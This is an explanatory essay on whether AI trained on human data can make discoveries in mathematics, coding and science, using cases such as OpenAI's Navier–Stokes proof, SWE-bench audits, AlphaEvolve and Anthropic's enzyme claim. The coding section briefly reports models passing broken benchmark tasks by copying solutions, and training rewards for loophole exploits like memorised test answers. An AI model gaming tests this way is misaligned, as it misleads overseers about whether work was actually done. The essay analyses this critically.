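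"Open" is an unreliable label too. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to an account reposted by SoylentNews, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed. Searches like this are useful and may save researchers a lot of time, because the mathematical literature is so scattered, but the results were already known. Any claim of a new theorem now needs a careful literature search as well as a correct proof.

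### The Navier–Stokes proof

The most prominent claim so far concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had proved that such a flow can break down, and released a written proof and a version in Lean.

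The system did a very large amount of new computation, whatever part recall of human mathematics played. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, around 10,000 copies of the model worked together for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages, and another model took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean. The copies produced about 130 billion tokens on this one problem, nearly as much text as the whole of Nemotron-CC-Math, which holds ten years' worth of mathematical web pages.

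Two weeks later, mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct, but experts found the 166-page manuscript very hard to read. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own work, thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting.

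There is also disagreement about what the proof establishes. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement, but mathematicians have to decide whether that statement is the one they cared about.

The proof is also weaker evidence of independent discovery than it first appears. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related equations. OpenAI says it began its effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that they had solved a related problem, and it recognises that their result came first. Knowing that a problem is within reach helps in deciding where to use 130 billion tokens. More seriously, Buckmaster and Alpöge alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data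 and used their ideas. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports the allegation and OpenAI's denial. Until that dispute is settled, outsiders can't tell how much of the central idea came from the model.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, International Business Times reports, and selected the results it judged significant. The average result used as much computation as about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, so most of this work took far less computation than the Navier–Stokes proof. If each group answered one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about 9 per cent of the problems. This is a rough estimate, because some groups contain partial solutions and OpenAI may have held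 back other results.

The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and a solution to the free group factor problem, which dates from the 1940s. Another manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros where the real part exceeds 7/8, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Any of these would be a major discovery, but mathematicians had not confirmed any of them at the time of that report.

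Corrections began within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and the other two depended on it. It also revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting statements, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the error, while other reports credit outside experts.

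These 17 manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the total, but this is not an estimate of the error rate because nobody had checked most of the rest. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Readers have only the manuscript for the other 58 per cent. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

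Human checking will be slow, partly because of the writing. One mathematician called some of the manuscripts "AI slop", while another found that those he looked at cited other people's work better than usual. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof. But Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release marked a new era for mathematics and ranked it above the Navier–Stokes proof.

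For now, the collection probably contains a good number of correct new theorems, because so many results have Lean proofs. The famous claims need to be judged one at a time, and a Lean proof of one result is no reason to trust an unchecked proof of another.

### How much credit imitation deserves

The most impressive results come from systems whose training is not public. Trinh and colleagues describe AlphaGeometry's training in full, and Hubert and colleagues describe AlphaProof's in some detail. OpenAI has published far less about GPT-6 Astra and the model behind the manuscripts. Both very likely learned from human text first and from checked outcomes later. OpenAI has not disclosed how much computation went to each stage, how many Lean proofs the models trained on, or whether they practised on problems like those they later solved.

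The new theorems therefore cannot settle the ceiling claim, which concerns imitation by itself. But they refute a broader claim that people sometimes draw from it, that a system built on human text can only repeat what people already know. OpenAI's chart of its base models' losses is some evidence that pretraining in particular helped, since the first model to solve long-standing mathematical problems consistently was also one of the best at predicting text. However, that model presumably had later training too, and better pretraining may have helped mainly by giving reinforcement learning a better starting point.

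OpenAI could run a much better test by giving the base model the same 4,000 problems and the same number of tokens, then using Lean to pick out any correct proofs. If the base model solved a good share of them, imitation plus a checker would be enough for discovery, and training on checked outcomes would mainly make discovery more efficient. If it solved almost none, Silver and Sutton would have the evidence their paper lacks. The result would also bear on the dispute over whether training on checked outcomes adds abilities or only makes a model use rare ones more often.

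It is also hard to tell how new the methods are. A theorem can be new even if every idea in its proof is familiar, and this is probably true of most theorems that people prove. One would expect a model that has read more mathematics than any person to make discoveries by combining known methods, and such discoveries resemble Swanson's hypothesis about fish oil. A new method would be stronger evidence, since mathematicians could use it to attack other problems. Nobody has sorted the 372 groups by whether the methods are new. Judging this for the Navier–Stokes proof may be impossible for now, because experts have to understand a proof before they can recognise what is new in it.

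On the evidence so far, the discovery claim is wrong in mathematics if it means that human text contains too little to start from. All the systems that proved important new theorems appear to have started from human text, and none needed observations of nature. The claim may still be right if it means that imitation alone would not have been enough.

### What a proof checker leaves unjudged

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone has to compare that statement with the question in ordinary language. There are few ready-made links between the two. In mathlib, only about 3 per cent of files carry tags that connect theorems to the Stacks Project, a large online reference work on algebraic geometry. An expert can make the comparison in minutes for an Olympiad problem, but a research theorem may depend on dozens of definitions, and a subtle mistake in any one of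 them can make the theorem trivial or change its meaning.

The software around the checker can also fail. Lean lets an author put the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so a careless count of theorems could include unproved ones. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), which analyses AI-written proofs, removes all such theorems. It also reports that an early version of the author's program used a Lean interface that silently discarded error messages, which could have hidden theorems that failed the check. A developer who rewards a model for passing a check has to guard against mistakes like these.

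A proof checker has no record of what mathematicians already know informally, so it would accept a rediscovered solution to an Erdős problem just as it would a new one. It also doesn't measure whether a proof explains anything. Mathematicians use the ideas in one proof to find the next, so an unreadable proof is of little use to them beyond establishing that the theorem is true.

The hardest judgement to automate is which questions are worth asking. Several mathematicians suspected that OpenAI's model had posed some of its own problems, because the questions were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that nobody at the company was likely to have thought of them. OpenAI did not answer when asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model can already generate questions that experts take seriously, though Buzzard's seven out of thirty suggests that many of its choices are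 poor.

AlphaGeometry's 100 million theorems are all correct, provided the engine's rules are sound, but a geometer would presumably find very few of them interesting. A model needs some signal other than correctness to pick out those few. Human text is an obvious source, since mathematicians show what they find important by what they study, cite and teach. However, a model that learned from it would inherit current fashions, which is Silver and Sutton's objection to human judgement in general. A developer could instead automatically count how often a theorem shortens the proofs of later ones. That would favour useful lemmas, but it would be slow to reward a question that opens a new subject, because the later theorems would not exist yet.

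## Applying the tests to coding

People have published far more code than mathematics, and a computer can check a program by running tests on it. But tests are less reliable than Lean, because Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid, while a set of tests accepts any program that gives the right results in the cases someone thought to include.

### How much public code survives filtering

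The largest open collection of source code is The Stack, which comes mostly from GitHub. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the second version, and Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* describes the third. The sizes in the table come from Hugging Face, which hosts the collection, except for the size of version 2's training set, which comes from Lozhkov and colleagues.

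| Version | Latest code | Raw size (terabytes) | Without near-copies (terabytes) | Training set (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2022 | 6.4 | 2.9 | 200 billion |
| 2 | 2023 | 67.5 | 32.1 | 775 billion |
| 3 | 2025 | 113.7 | 99.3 | 4.9 trillion |

To remove near-copies, the builders group files whose five-token sequences overlap by at least 70 per cent and keep one from each group. Further filters drop machine-written files, encoded data and other text of little training value. In version 3, about 14 per cent of the raw code, measured by size, reached the training set.

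The training set grew sixfold between versions 2 and 3, although the raw collection grew by only about 70 per cent. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a bug had made version 2 discard more files than its builders intended. As with mathematical web pages, earlier filters had probably thrown away much of the added text.

Licences reduce the supply of code further. Versions 2 and 3 leave out files whose licences restrict reuse but keep files with no licence, even though nobody has been given permission to reuse them. A developer who insists on explicit permission has much less code to use. *Common Corpus* (2025) kept only permissively licensed code from the first two versions and applied some quality filters, which left 283 billion tokens.

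Even so, 4.9 trillion tokens is 14 times the largest total for mathematics in the previous section, and about 14 per cent of a training run as long as Qwen3's. A developer would need 11 passes over version 3 to keep that share in a run of 400 trillion tokens, the size forecast for 2028. Developers of specialised models already repeat code. Lozhkov and colleagues trained StarCoder2-15B for about 4.5 passes over 913 billion tokens of code and related text.

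These totals don't measure how much of the code meets Silver and Sutton's standard, which is that it would improve a model that already programs well. They also leave out private code, which may be better than the code in the average public project.

### What repositories leave out

Version 3 contains a single snapshot of each project. A project's history records every saved version of every file, but it contains much less new code than its size suggests. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, measured the histories of 306 randomly chosen public projects and found that a typical one holds the equivalent of 19 copies of the current code. About nine tenths of each changed file existed before the change, and removing near-copies reduces the 19 to about two.

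The widely used program that Chopra tested for that step ignores dates when choosing which version of a file to keep. For about half of all files it keeps an old version, possibly with bugs that someone has since fixed. Sorting the versions newest first largely solves the problem.

Even a complete history records only what programmers chose to save. A programmer may spend an afternoon reading error messages and trying twenty fixes, then save a three-line change. A model trained on that change learns the fix, but the data doesn't show how the programmer found it.

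Pull requests, in which programmers propose changes and others review them, preserve some of this reasoning. Lozhkov and colleagues started with about 300 million and kept 3.3 million after removing those from bots, those that nobody had approved or merged, and other unsuitable ones. The remaining pull requests contained 19.5 billion tokens, or 2 per cent of StarCoder2-15B's data. Reviewers comment mostly on finished attempts, so these discussions still omit most of the failures.

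### The decline of Stack Overflow

Programmers used to explain their problems in public on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* reports that the number of questions fell from 207,204 in March 2014, the site's busiest month, to 1,442 in July 2026. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* notes that the decline began around 2014, so language models did not start it, though they probably hastened it. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reports a drop of 78 per cent in the year to December 2025 and attributes it to AI assistants built into programmers' tools.

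The site has lost nearly all its novel questions as well as its routine ones, although at first it seemed to be losing only the routine ones. A study by Sharma and Li, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders*, found that after ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4 per cent, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9 per cent, or about 1,672 a month. Those two figures for novel questions imply roughly 43,000 a month before the rise, whereas the whole site received 1,442 questions in July 2026.

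The lost volume of text hardly matters. Lozhkov and colleagues got about 10 billion tokens from 11.4 million questions and their answers, an average of 900 tokens each. At that rate, the questions from July 2026 would add 1.3 million tokens, about as much as nine books. The loss of content matters more, because when a new programming tool fails, there may no longer be a public record of what went wrong and what fixed it. The companies that run AI assistants may see such problems in their users' conversations, but other developers can't see them.

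Models also write a growing part of the code that remains. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* notes that a 2025 crawl of GitHub contains a substantial amount of code that models wrote or helped write, but it doesn't give the percentage, and I know of no reliable figure for public code as a whole.

Estimating the share from version 3 would be hard, because a snapshot doesn't show who added which lines or when. Such code isn't necessarily bad training material. If a programmer ran it, corrected it and kept it, it resembles checked generation more than free generation, but code that nobody ran lacks this check.

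### Why code can outlast its human examples

A model can run a program and read the error message within seconds, so it can produce for itself the failed attempts that repositories leave out. It can also try a new programming tool before anyone has described it. As in mathematics, suitable tasks are then the scarce resource.

Coding tasks usually come from a project's own history. A developer restores the code to its state before a bug was fixed, gives the model the bug report, and rewards it if the project's tests pass. People wrote the code, the report and the tests, and the number of recorded bugs limits the number of tasks.

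*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) compares this method with one in which the model makes its own tasks. A single model introduces a bug into a real project in one role and tries to repair it in another, using the same tools in both. As the model gets better at repairs, it can also introduce harder bugs.

Throughout training, the self-play model scored higher on both benchmarks than the model trained on human-written reports and tests. The two models used the same settings and projects, so the comparison is fairly clean. Self-play also did better than practising repairs on a fixed set of bugs from earlier rounds, so continuing to produce new bugs helped. But people had written all of the projects, and the method requires software that already works.

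*Absolute Zero* (2025) also does without the projects. The model writes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to find the output. The model then practises three kinds of puzzle: predicting the output, finding an input that produces a given output, and reconstructing the program from examples. Competing systems in the paper's comparison trained on between 2,000 and 484,000 curated problems, while Absolute Zero is listed as "No data".

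That label applies only to the reinforcement learning. Absolute Zero starts from Qwen2.5-7B or its coding version, both of which had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code. Its results are good evidence that a pretrained model can do without human-written tasks, but they don't test whether pretraining itself is necessary.

Newer systems add back some outside guidance, since a model that chooses its own exercises can evidently become good at ones that aren't useful. *SWE-growth* (2026) argues that a valid repair task may still teach the current model nothing, and uses a stronger teacher model to find tasks it can learn from. It also describes Anchored Self-Play, which keeps returning to reference examples so that the invented bugs stay realistic.

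### Beating the best student teams

The clearest comparison with people comes from the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), in which university teams write programs that must pass the judges' hidden tests. At the 2025 world finals, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11.

That score beat every team's in the contest, but only by one problem, and the competitors were students rather than the best professional programmers. The judges already knew how to solve every problem, so the result doesn't measure the ability to make discoveries. Contest problems suit automatic checking unusually well, because they specify exactly what a program must do and leave its design open. Like the mathematical results, this one can't show what imitation alone would have achieved.

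### How AlphaEvolve searches for new algorithms

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, is better evidence on discovery. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A person supplies instructions, a starting program, and an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidates. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
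2. A language model proposes changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs and scores the new programs.
4. The best correct programs go into the database, where later prompts can draw on them.

If the database kept only the highest-scoring programs, it would soon fill with minor variations on one idea. AlphaEvolve can avoid this by running several separate populations, or by keeping the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one. A program that scores poorly now may contain an idea that a later change makes useful.

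The cycle improves the programs but leaves the language model unchanged. New results come from an existing model, a large number of attempts, and an evaluator that selects which attempts to build on.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) recounts. The school method needs 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using it twice handles the 4×4 case with 49. Across 54 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve matched the best known method in 38, improved on it in 14 and fell short in two.

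Saving one multiplication matters because the same method works when each entry is itself a large block of numbers. For matrices with 4,096 rows, a computer can apply the method six times over, which takes 48^6 multiplications instead of 49^6, a reduction of 12 per cent.

People soon improved on the result. AlphaEvolve's method used complex numbers, but within weeks *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for them. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduced the other operations, mostly additions, to 204.

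Those additions are the main obstacle to using the method. With 204 of them, multiplying matrices with N rows takes about 7.4 × N^2.792 operations in total, compared with 6 × N^2.807 for a standard form of Strassen's method. The new method is a real discovery, but it needs fewer operations only when the matrices have more than about a million rows, so its practical value is still small.

Researchers have also used AlphaEvolve on the theoretical question of how low that exponent can go. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that searches for upper bounds, and each run took about five hours on one graphics processor. Rounding errors could have made a false bound look valid, so the researchers checked the final bound in exact arithmetic.

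AlphaEvolve's results therefore refute the stronger reading of the discovery claim for algorithms, as the new theorems did for mathematics. But AlphaEvolve needed an exact score to get those results, and most software has no comparable score.

### Tests that reject good code and accept bad code

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 repair tasks from real Python projects. A model receives a bug report and the code, and passes if its repair satisfies hidden tests. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 tasks that an OpenAI model did not reliably solve and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent).

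In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the report did not mention. One test called a function by the name get_annotation, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests covered features that the report did not mention. One report described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

The audit covered difficult tasks, so its figure of 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole set. But even if the other tasks were all sound, the 82 bad ones would make up 16 per cent of the benchmark, and a model that failed only those would score 83.6 per cent. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and at least part of this apparent slowdown in AI coding was due to the limits of the test.

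Some models had seen the answers in training, so they passed tasks that should have been almost impossible. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the bug report for some tasks. Such answers are hard to keep out of training data. Chopra found that a typical SWE-bench repair survives in 18 later versions of the files it changed.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that 200 of the 731 public tasks were broken according to an automated review, and 249 according to human engineers. An independent audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable as stated.

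The best models nevertheless passed 587 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, or 80.3 per cent. Even if they solved every sound task, at least 56 of the tasks they passed must have been broken, or 105 by the engineers' count. Some of these passes may have been incomplete repairs, because the engineers found that inadequate tests were the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark. Others may have come from copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

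Faults like these do more harm in training, because each test result changes the model. If a test rejects correct code for not using a name that the task never stated, training discourages a good solution and rewards guessing what the tester had in mind. If a sorting test checks only three lists, a program that stores the three answers gets full reward. A developer can add random inputs and remove the later history, but has to think of each loophole before the model finds it.

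OpenAI traces many of the faults to the tests' original purpose. Programmers wrote them to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion, rather than to define what any correct solution must do, so more tests of the same kind would not solve the problem. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks specifically for models, which again makes human judgement the limiting resource.

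### Qualities that no quick test measures

A program can pass every test and still be poor software. Other programmers may find it impossible to follow, or it may solve a problem its users don't have. Speed and memory use are easy to measure, but good design shows mainly in how easily people can change the program later, perhaps years after its author finished it.

A developer could approximate that check by asking a second model to make a series of later changes and counting how many succeed. This would take much more computation than running a test suite, and it would favour code that suits the second model but may not suit people. Someone would also have to choose changes that resemble what users will request.

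Approved pull requests contain human reviewers' judgements of design, including their blind spots. Usefulness is even harder to assess, because users often discover what they want only after trying a program. Their reactions are a kind of experience in Silver and Sutton's sense, since they come from the world rather than from existing text. But these reactions arrive slowly and depend on what people can recognise as better.

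## Applying the tests to science

A computer can check a proof or test a program by itself, but checking most scientific claims requires a measurement, which takes materials, equipment and time. Besides the papers people have written, science also has recorded measurements, which can contain facts that nobody has noticed.

### How much science people have published

Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for research papers, lists more than 200 million papers. If each had 5,000 words, or about 6,250 tokens, they would total 1.25 trillion tokens, which is 3.5 per cent of the text that Qwen3 trained on. The true total is probably lower, because some entries are short. Scientists publish roughly three million papers a year, which adds about 19 billion tokens, far too few to keep up with training sets that grow 2.4-fold a year.

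Much of this text is behind paywalls. Piwowar, Priem and colleagues estimated in *The state of OA* (2018) that at least 28 per cent of the scholarly literature was free to read, and that 45 per cent of articles published in 2015 were. At 28 per cent, the free text would be about 0.35 trillion tokens. The free share has probably risen since, and a rich developer can license some of the rest.

Journals also seldom publish failed experiments, so a model trained only on journal papers learns from many recipes that worked and few that didn't. In *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments* (2016), Raccuglia and colleagues trained a program on old laboratory notebooks, including the failures. The conditions it chose produced the intended type of crystal 89 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for conditions the chemists chose. The notebooks held useful information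 that the published papers did not, though this comparison doesn't show how much the failures contributed.

Bench skill is harder to recover because lab notebooks don't record it. A protocol may include the instruction to mix a solution gently, but a new student learns what "gently" means by watching someone do it and ruining a few samples.

### Why more papers cannot replace a missing experiment

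Suppose two explanations of a disease, A and B, fit every published result equally well. The rule for updating beliefs is

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability if B is true)

For the existing literature, the fraction in brackets is 1, so even odds between A and B stay even however many reviews and textbooks a model reads. Suppose an experiment then produces a result that has a probability of 90 per cent under A and 10 per cent under B. The fraction is now 9, and the probability of A rises from 50 to 90 per cent.

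A model could still help by proposing that experiment, or by finding an old result that separates the two explanations. Swanson's work on fish oil began with such a search. BrainBench suggests that models can often predict how an experiment will turn out, but even a good prediction only helps researchers decide which experiments to run first.

### What AlphaFold learned from

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the chain cheaply from DNA, but measuring the shape, usually with X-rays or an electron microscope, can take months or years. Since 1971, biologists have deposited the shapes they measure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

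Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 to predict a protein's shape from its chain, using about 170,000 of these structures. Jumper, Evans and colleagues describe the method in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021). The program first collects related proteins from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close together in the folded protein. A neural network uses such clues to predict the shape, and training adjusts the network to bring its predictions closer to the measured shapes.

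To get more training data, the researchers also had a trained version of the network predict structures for about 350,000 more chains. They kept the high-confidence parts and trained a new network on both predicted and measured structures. This improved its accuracy, which fits the finding for text that synthetic data is safest when the developer keeps the real data too.

The main test was a 2020 contest in which the organisers held back newly measured structures. AlphaFold's median error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Google DeepMind later published predictions for over 200 million proteins, or about 1,200 for every structure in the training set.

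No person can work out a protein's shape from its amino acids as accurately as AlphaFold, so AlphaFold is superhuman at this task. It became so by supervised learning on a fixed dataset, without trial and error. This does not refute Silver and Sutton's ceiling claim, because AlphaFold learned from structures that people had measured and did not imitate human judgments. A model that learns from measurements can find regularities no chemist has noticed, whereas it might inherit chemists' shared mistakes if it learned from their opinions.

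AlphaFold is also limited by the measurements it learned from. Jumper and colleagues found that its accuracy fell sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives. Many proteins change shape as they work, but the archive mostly holds one shape for each, so AlphaFold is weaker at predicting movement. The archive also contains far fewer structures of RNA, the molecule that carries copies of genetic instructions, and predictions for RNA have been much less reliable. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* attributes AlphaFold's strength to a narrow, specialised source of data that took decades to collect. Few other parts of biology have a comparable source.

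Predicted structures can still help biologists find enzymes that nobody had catalogued. Biologists usually look for new enzymes by searching for sequences similar to those of known ones, which misses relatives whose sequences have become too different. According to the Innovative Genomics Institute, Jennifer Doudna and her colleagues combined AlphaFold 2's structures with older software to find previously unidentified Cas13 enzymes, a family related to the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

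### Laboratories that supply new measurements

If the useful measurements run out, someone has to make more. Adaptyv, a protein-testing company, has built automated equipment that makes and tests proteins from sequences that people or AI agents send over the internet. Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 designed binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target, and Anthropic used Adaptyv's service to test them. Adaptyv reports that the models matched or beat human experts on many of the tasks. Both companies gain from that conclusion, and according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, the findings have not had outside peer review. But two outside laboratories measured whether the proteins bound, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the designs.

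In the same article, Claude analysed a file from an instrument that separates a chemical mixture and weighs its molecules. A chemist needs 30 minutes to an hour per sample, and Claude finished its report within 25 minutes. The laboratory's own report had arrived four days after the first measurement, but most of that time can't have been spent on analysis. Faster analysis does little to shorten the wait for the instrument or for the person who prepares the samples.

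Larger automated experiments have begun to appear. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to find cheaper ways of making protein outside living cells. The system tried more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost by about 40 per cent. But R1-Zero made more than 100 times as many attempts in training, and mixing liquids in small wells is among the easiest kinds of experiment to automate. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told Scripps News that robots are not close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.

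An automated laboratory can also repeat a mistake across many experiments. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and more software identified the products from their X-ray patterns. Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined the results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different metal atoms share positions in the crystal at random. The predictions had wrongly assumed that each metal occupies its own regular positions.

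The robots may have worked well, but the interpretation of the X-ray patterns was weak. In a system that learns from its own results, errors in that interpretation would become errors in the reward, so a model trained on those 41 successes would have learned that ignoring disorder leads to discoveries.

Two companies are betting that experiments can replace the internet as a source of training data. Periodic Labs, founded by former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers, raised $300 million in September 2025 to build laboratories for materials science. The company makes much the same argument as Silver and Sutton, and adds that its laboratories will record the negative results that journals leave out. Lila Sciences, which raised $235 million that month, plans automated laboratories for biology, chemistry and materials. The size of these investments is not evidence that the data will make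 a model better at science in general. Either company could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one with its laboratory data and one without, and comparing how well they predict the results of experiments that neither has seen.

### The disputed enzyme discovery

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced on 23 September that Claude had made a biological discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*, about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and have many uses in biotechnology. They collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, chose about 3,500 systems for a closer look and reduced those to 20.

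One agent noticed similar DNA sequences repeating at regular intervals beside a reverse transcriptase. Researchers discovered CRISPR through a similar repeating pattern. The enzyme, a neighbouring gene and the repeats make up a system that Anthropic named ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs mainly in viruses that infect bacteria.

The search used about 210 million tokens, a small number by recent standards. OpenAI's agents produced some 600 times as many for the Navier–Stokes proof. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues give a plausible reason why the search worked. The databases hold billions of protein sequences and double in size every four years. Ordinary software sorts the sequences by features that someone chose in advance, so it misses other oddities. A biologist reading the DNA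 would notice these oddities but can read only a tiny part of it. Claude could read far more and still pick out oddities it had not been told to look for.

Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out that a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had already described part of the system, namely a reverse transcriptase of this kind in a giant virus called MarsHill and the non-coding DNA beside it. Anthropic claims that Claude recognised the repeats, connected them with the neighbouring gene and saw that the three parts form a family.

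The laboratory evidence is limited too, and all of it comes from human scientists. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* explains that Anthropic's team found many small RNA molecules copied from the repeats in data from a 2022 experiment, in which other researchers had recorded the RNA in infected bacteria without studying ART. The team then put the repeats into *E. coli* and found small RNAs again. Nobody has shown whether the enzyme is active, whether it uses those RNAs, or what the system does for the virus. More reading is unlikely to answer those questions.

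Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had already found the same thing. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says he first found the enzymes in 2022, and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before the announcement, using the same 2022 data that Anthropic says its AI located. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude.

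Mestre told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. He said information about it might have reached the model in training or, as he thinks more likely, the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's unpublished work.

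Yoon and colleagues offer some evidence that Claude Mythos 5 worked out the pattern for itself. In the records of its sessions, Claude examined the DNA directly and remarked on the repeats, and the researchers traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Claude therefore probably noticed the repeats, but something in its training could still have made this enzyme seem worth a closer look.

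A cleaner test would be easy to run. Someone outside Anthropic could insert invented oddities beside randomly chosen enzymes in a copy of the database, then count how many the agents report and how many false alarms they raise. Because the oddities would be new, a leaked dissertation couldn't help the agents find them. The test would also measure how often the agents are right when they call something interesting, which a single success can't do.

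Mestre's preferred explanation is harder to test because human direction is a matter of degree. The biologists chose the enzyme family, which was a promising one. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that the first author, Peter Yoon, used to work in Doudna's laboratory. But Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought it was a real change that the agents had to judge for themselves what was interesting in the data.

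If both sides are telling the truth, Claude independently found in 21 hours what a specialist group had found over several years and not yet published. That would be impressive, and the agreement between the two results would make the pattern more credible. But Claude would not have gone beyond human knowledge, because a few people already had the result. If Mestre's work leaked into the training data, we can't use the episode to judge whether Claude can make discoveries.

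Silver and Sutton's discovery claim is ambiguous about what counts as "human data". People collected the data in sequence databases, but the databases contain biological systems no one has described, because machines read DNA much faster than biologists can study it. This part of science is short of time to study the data rather than short of data, and a model trained largely on human text may be able to do some of that study.

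### Two research questions that agents could not answer

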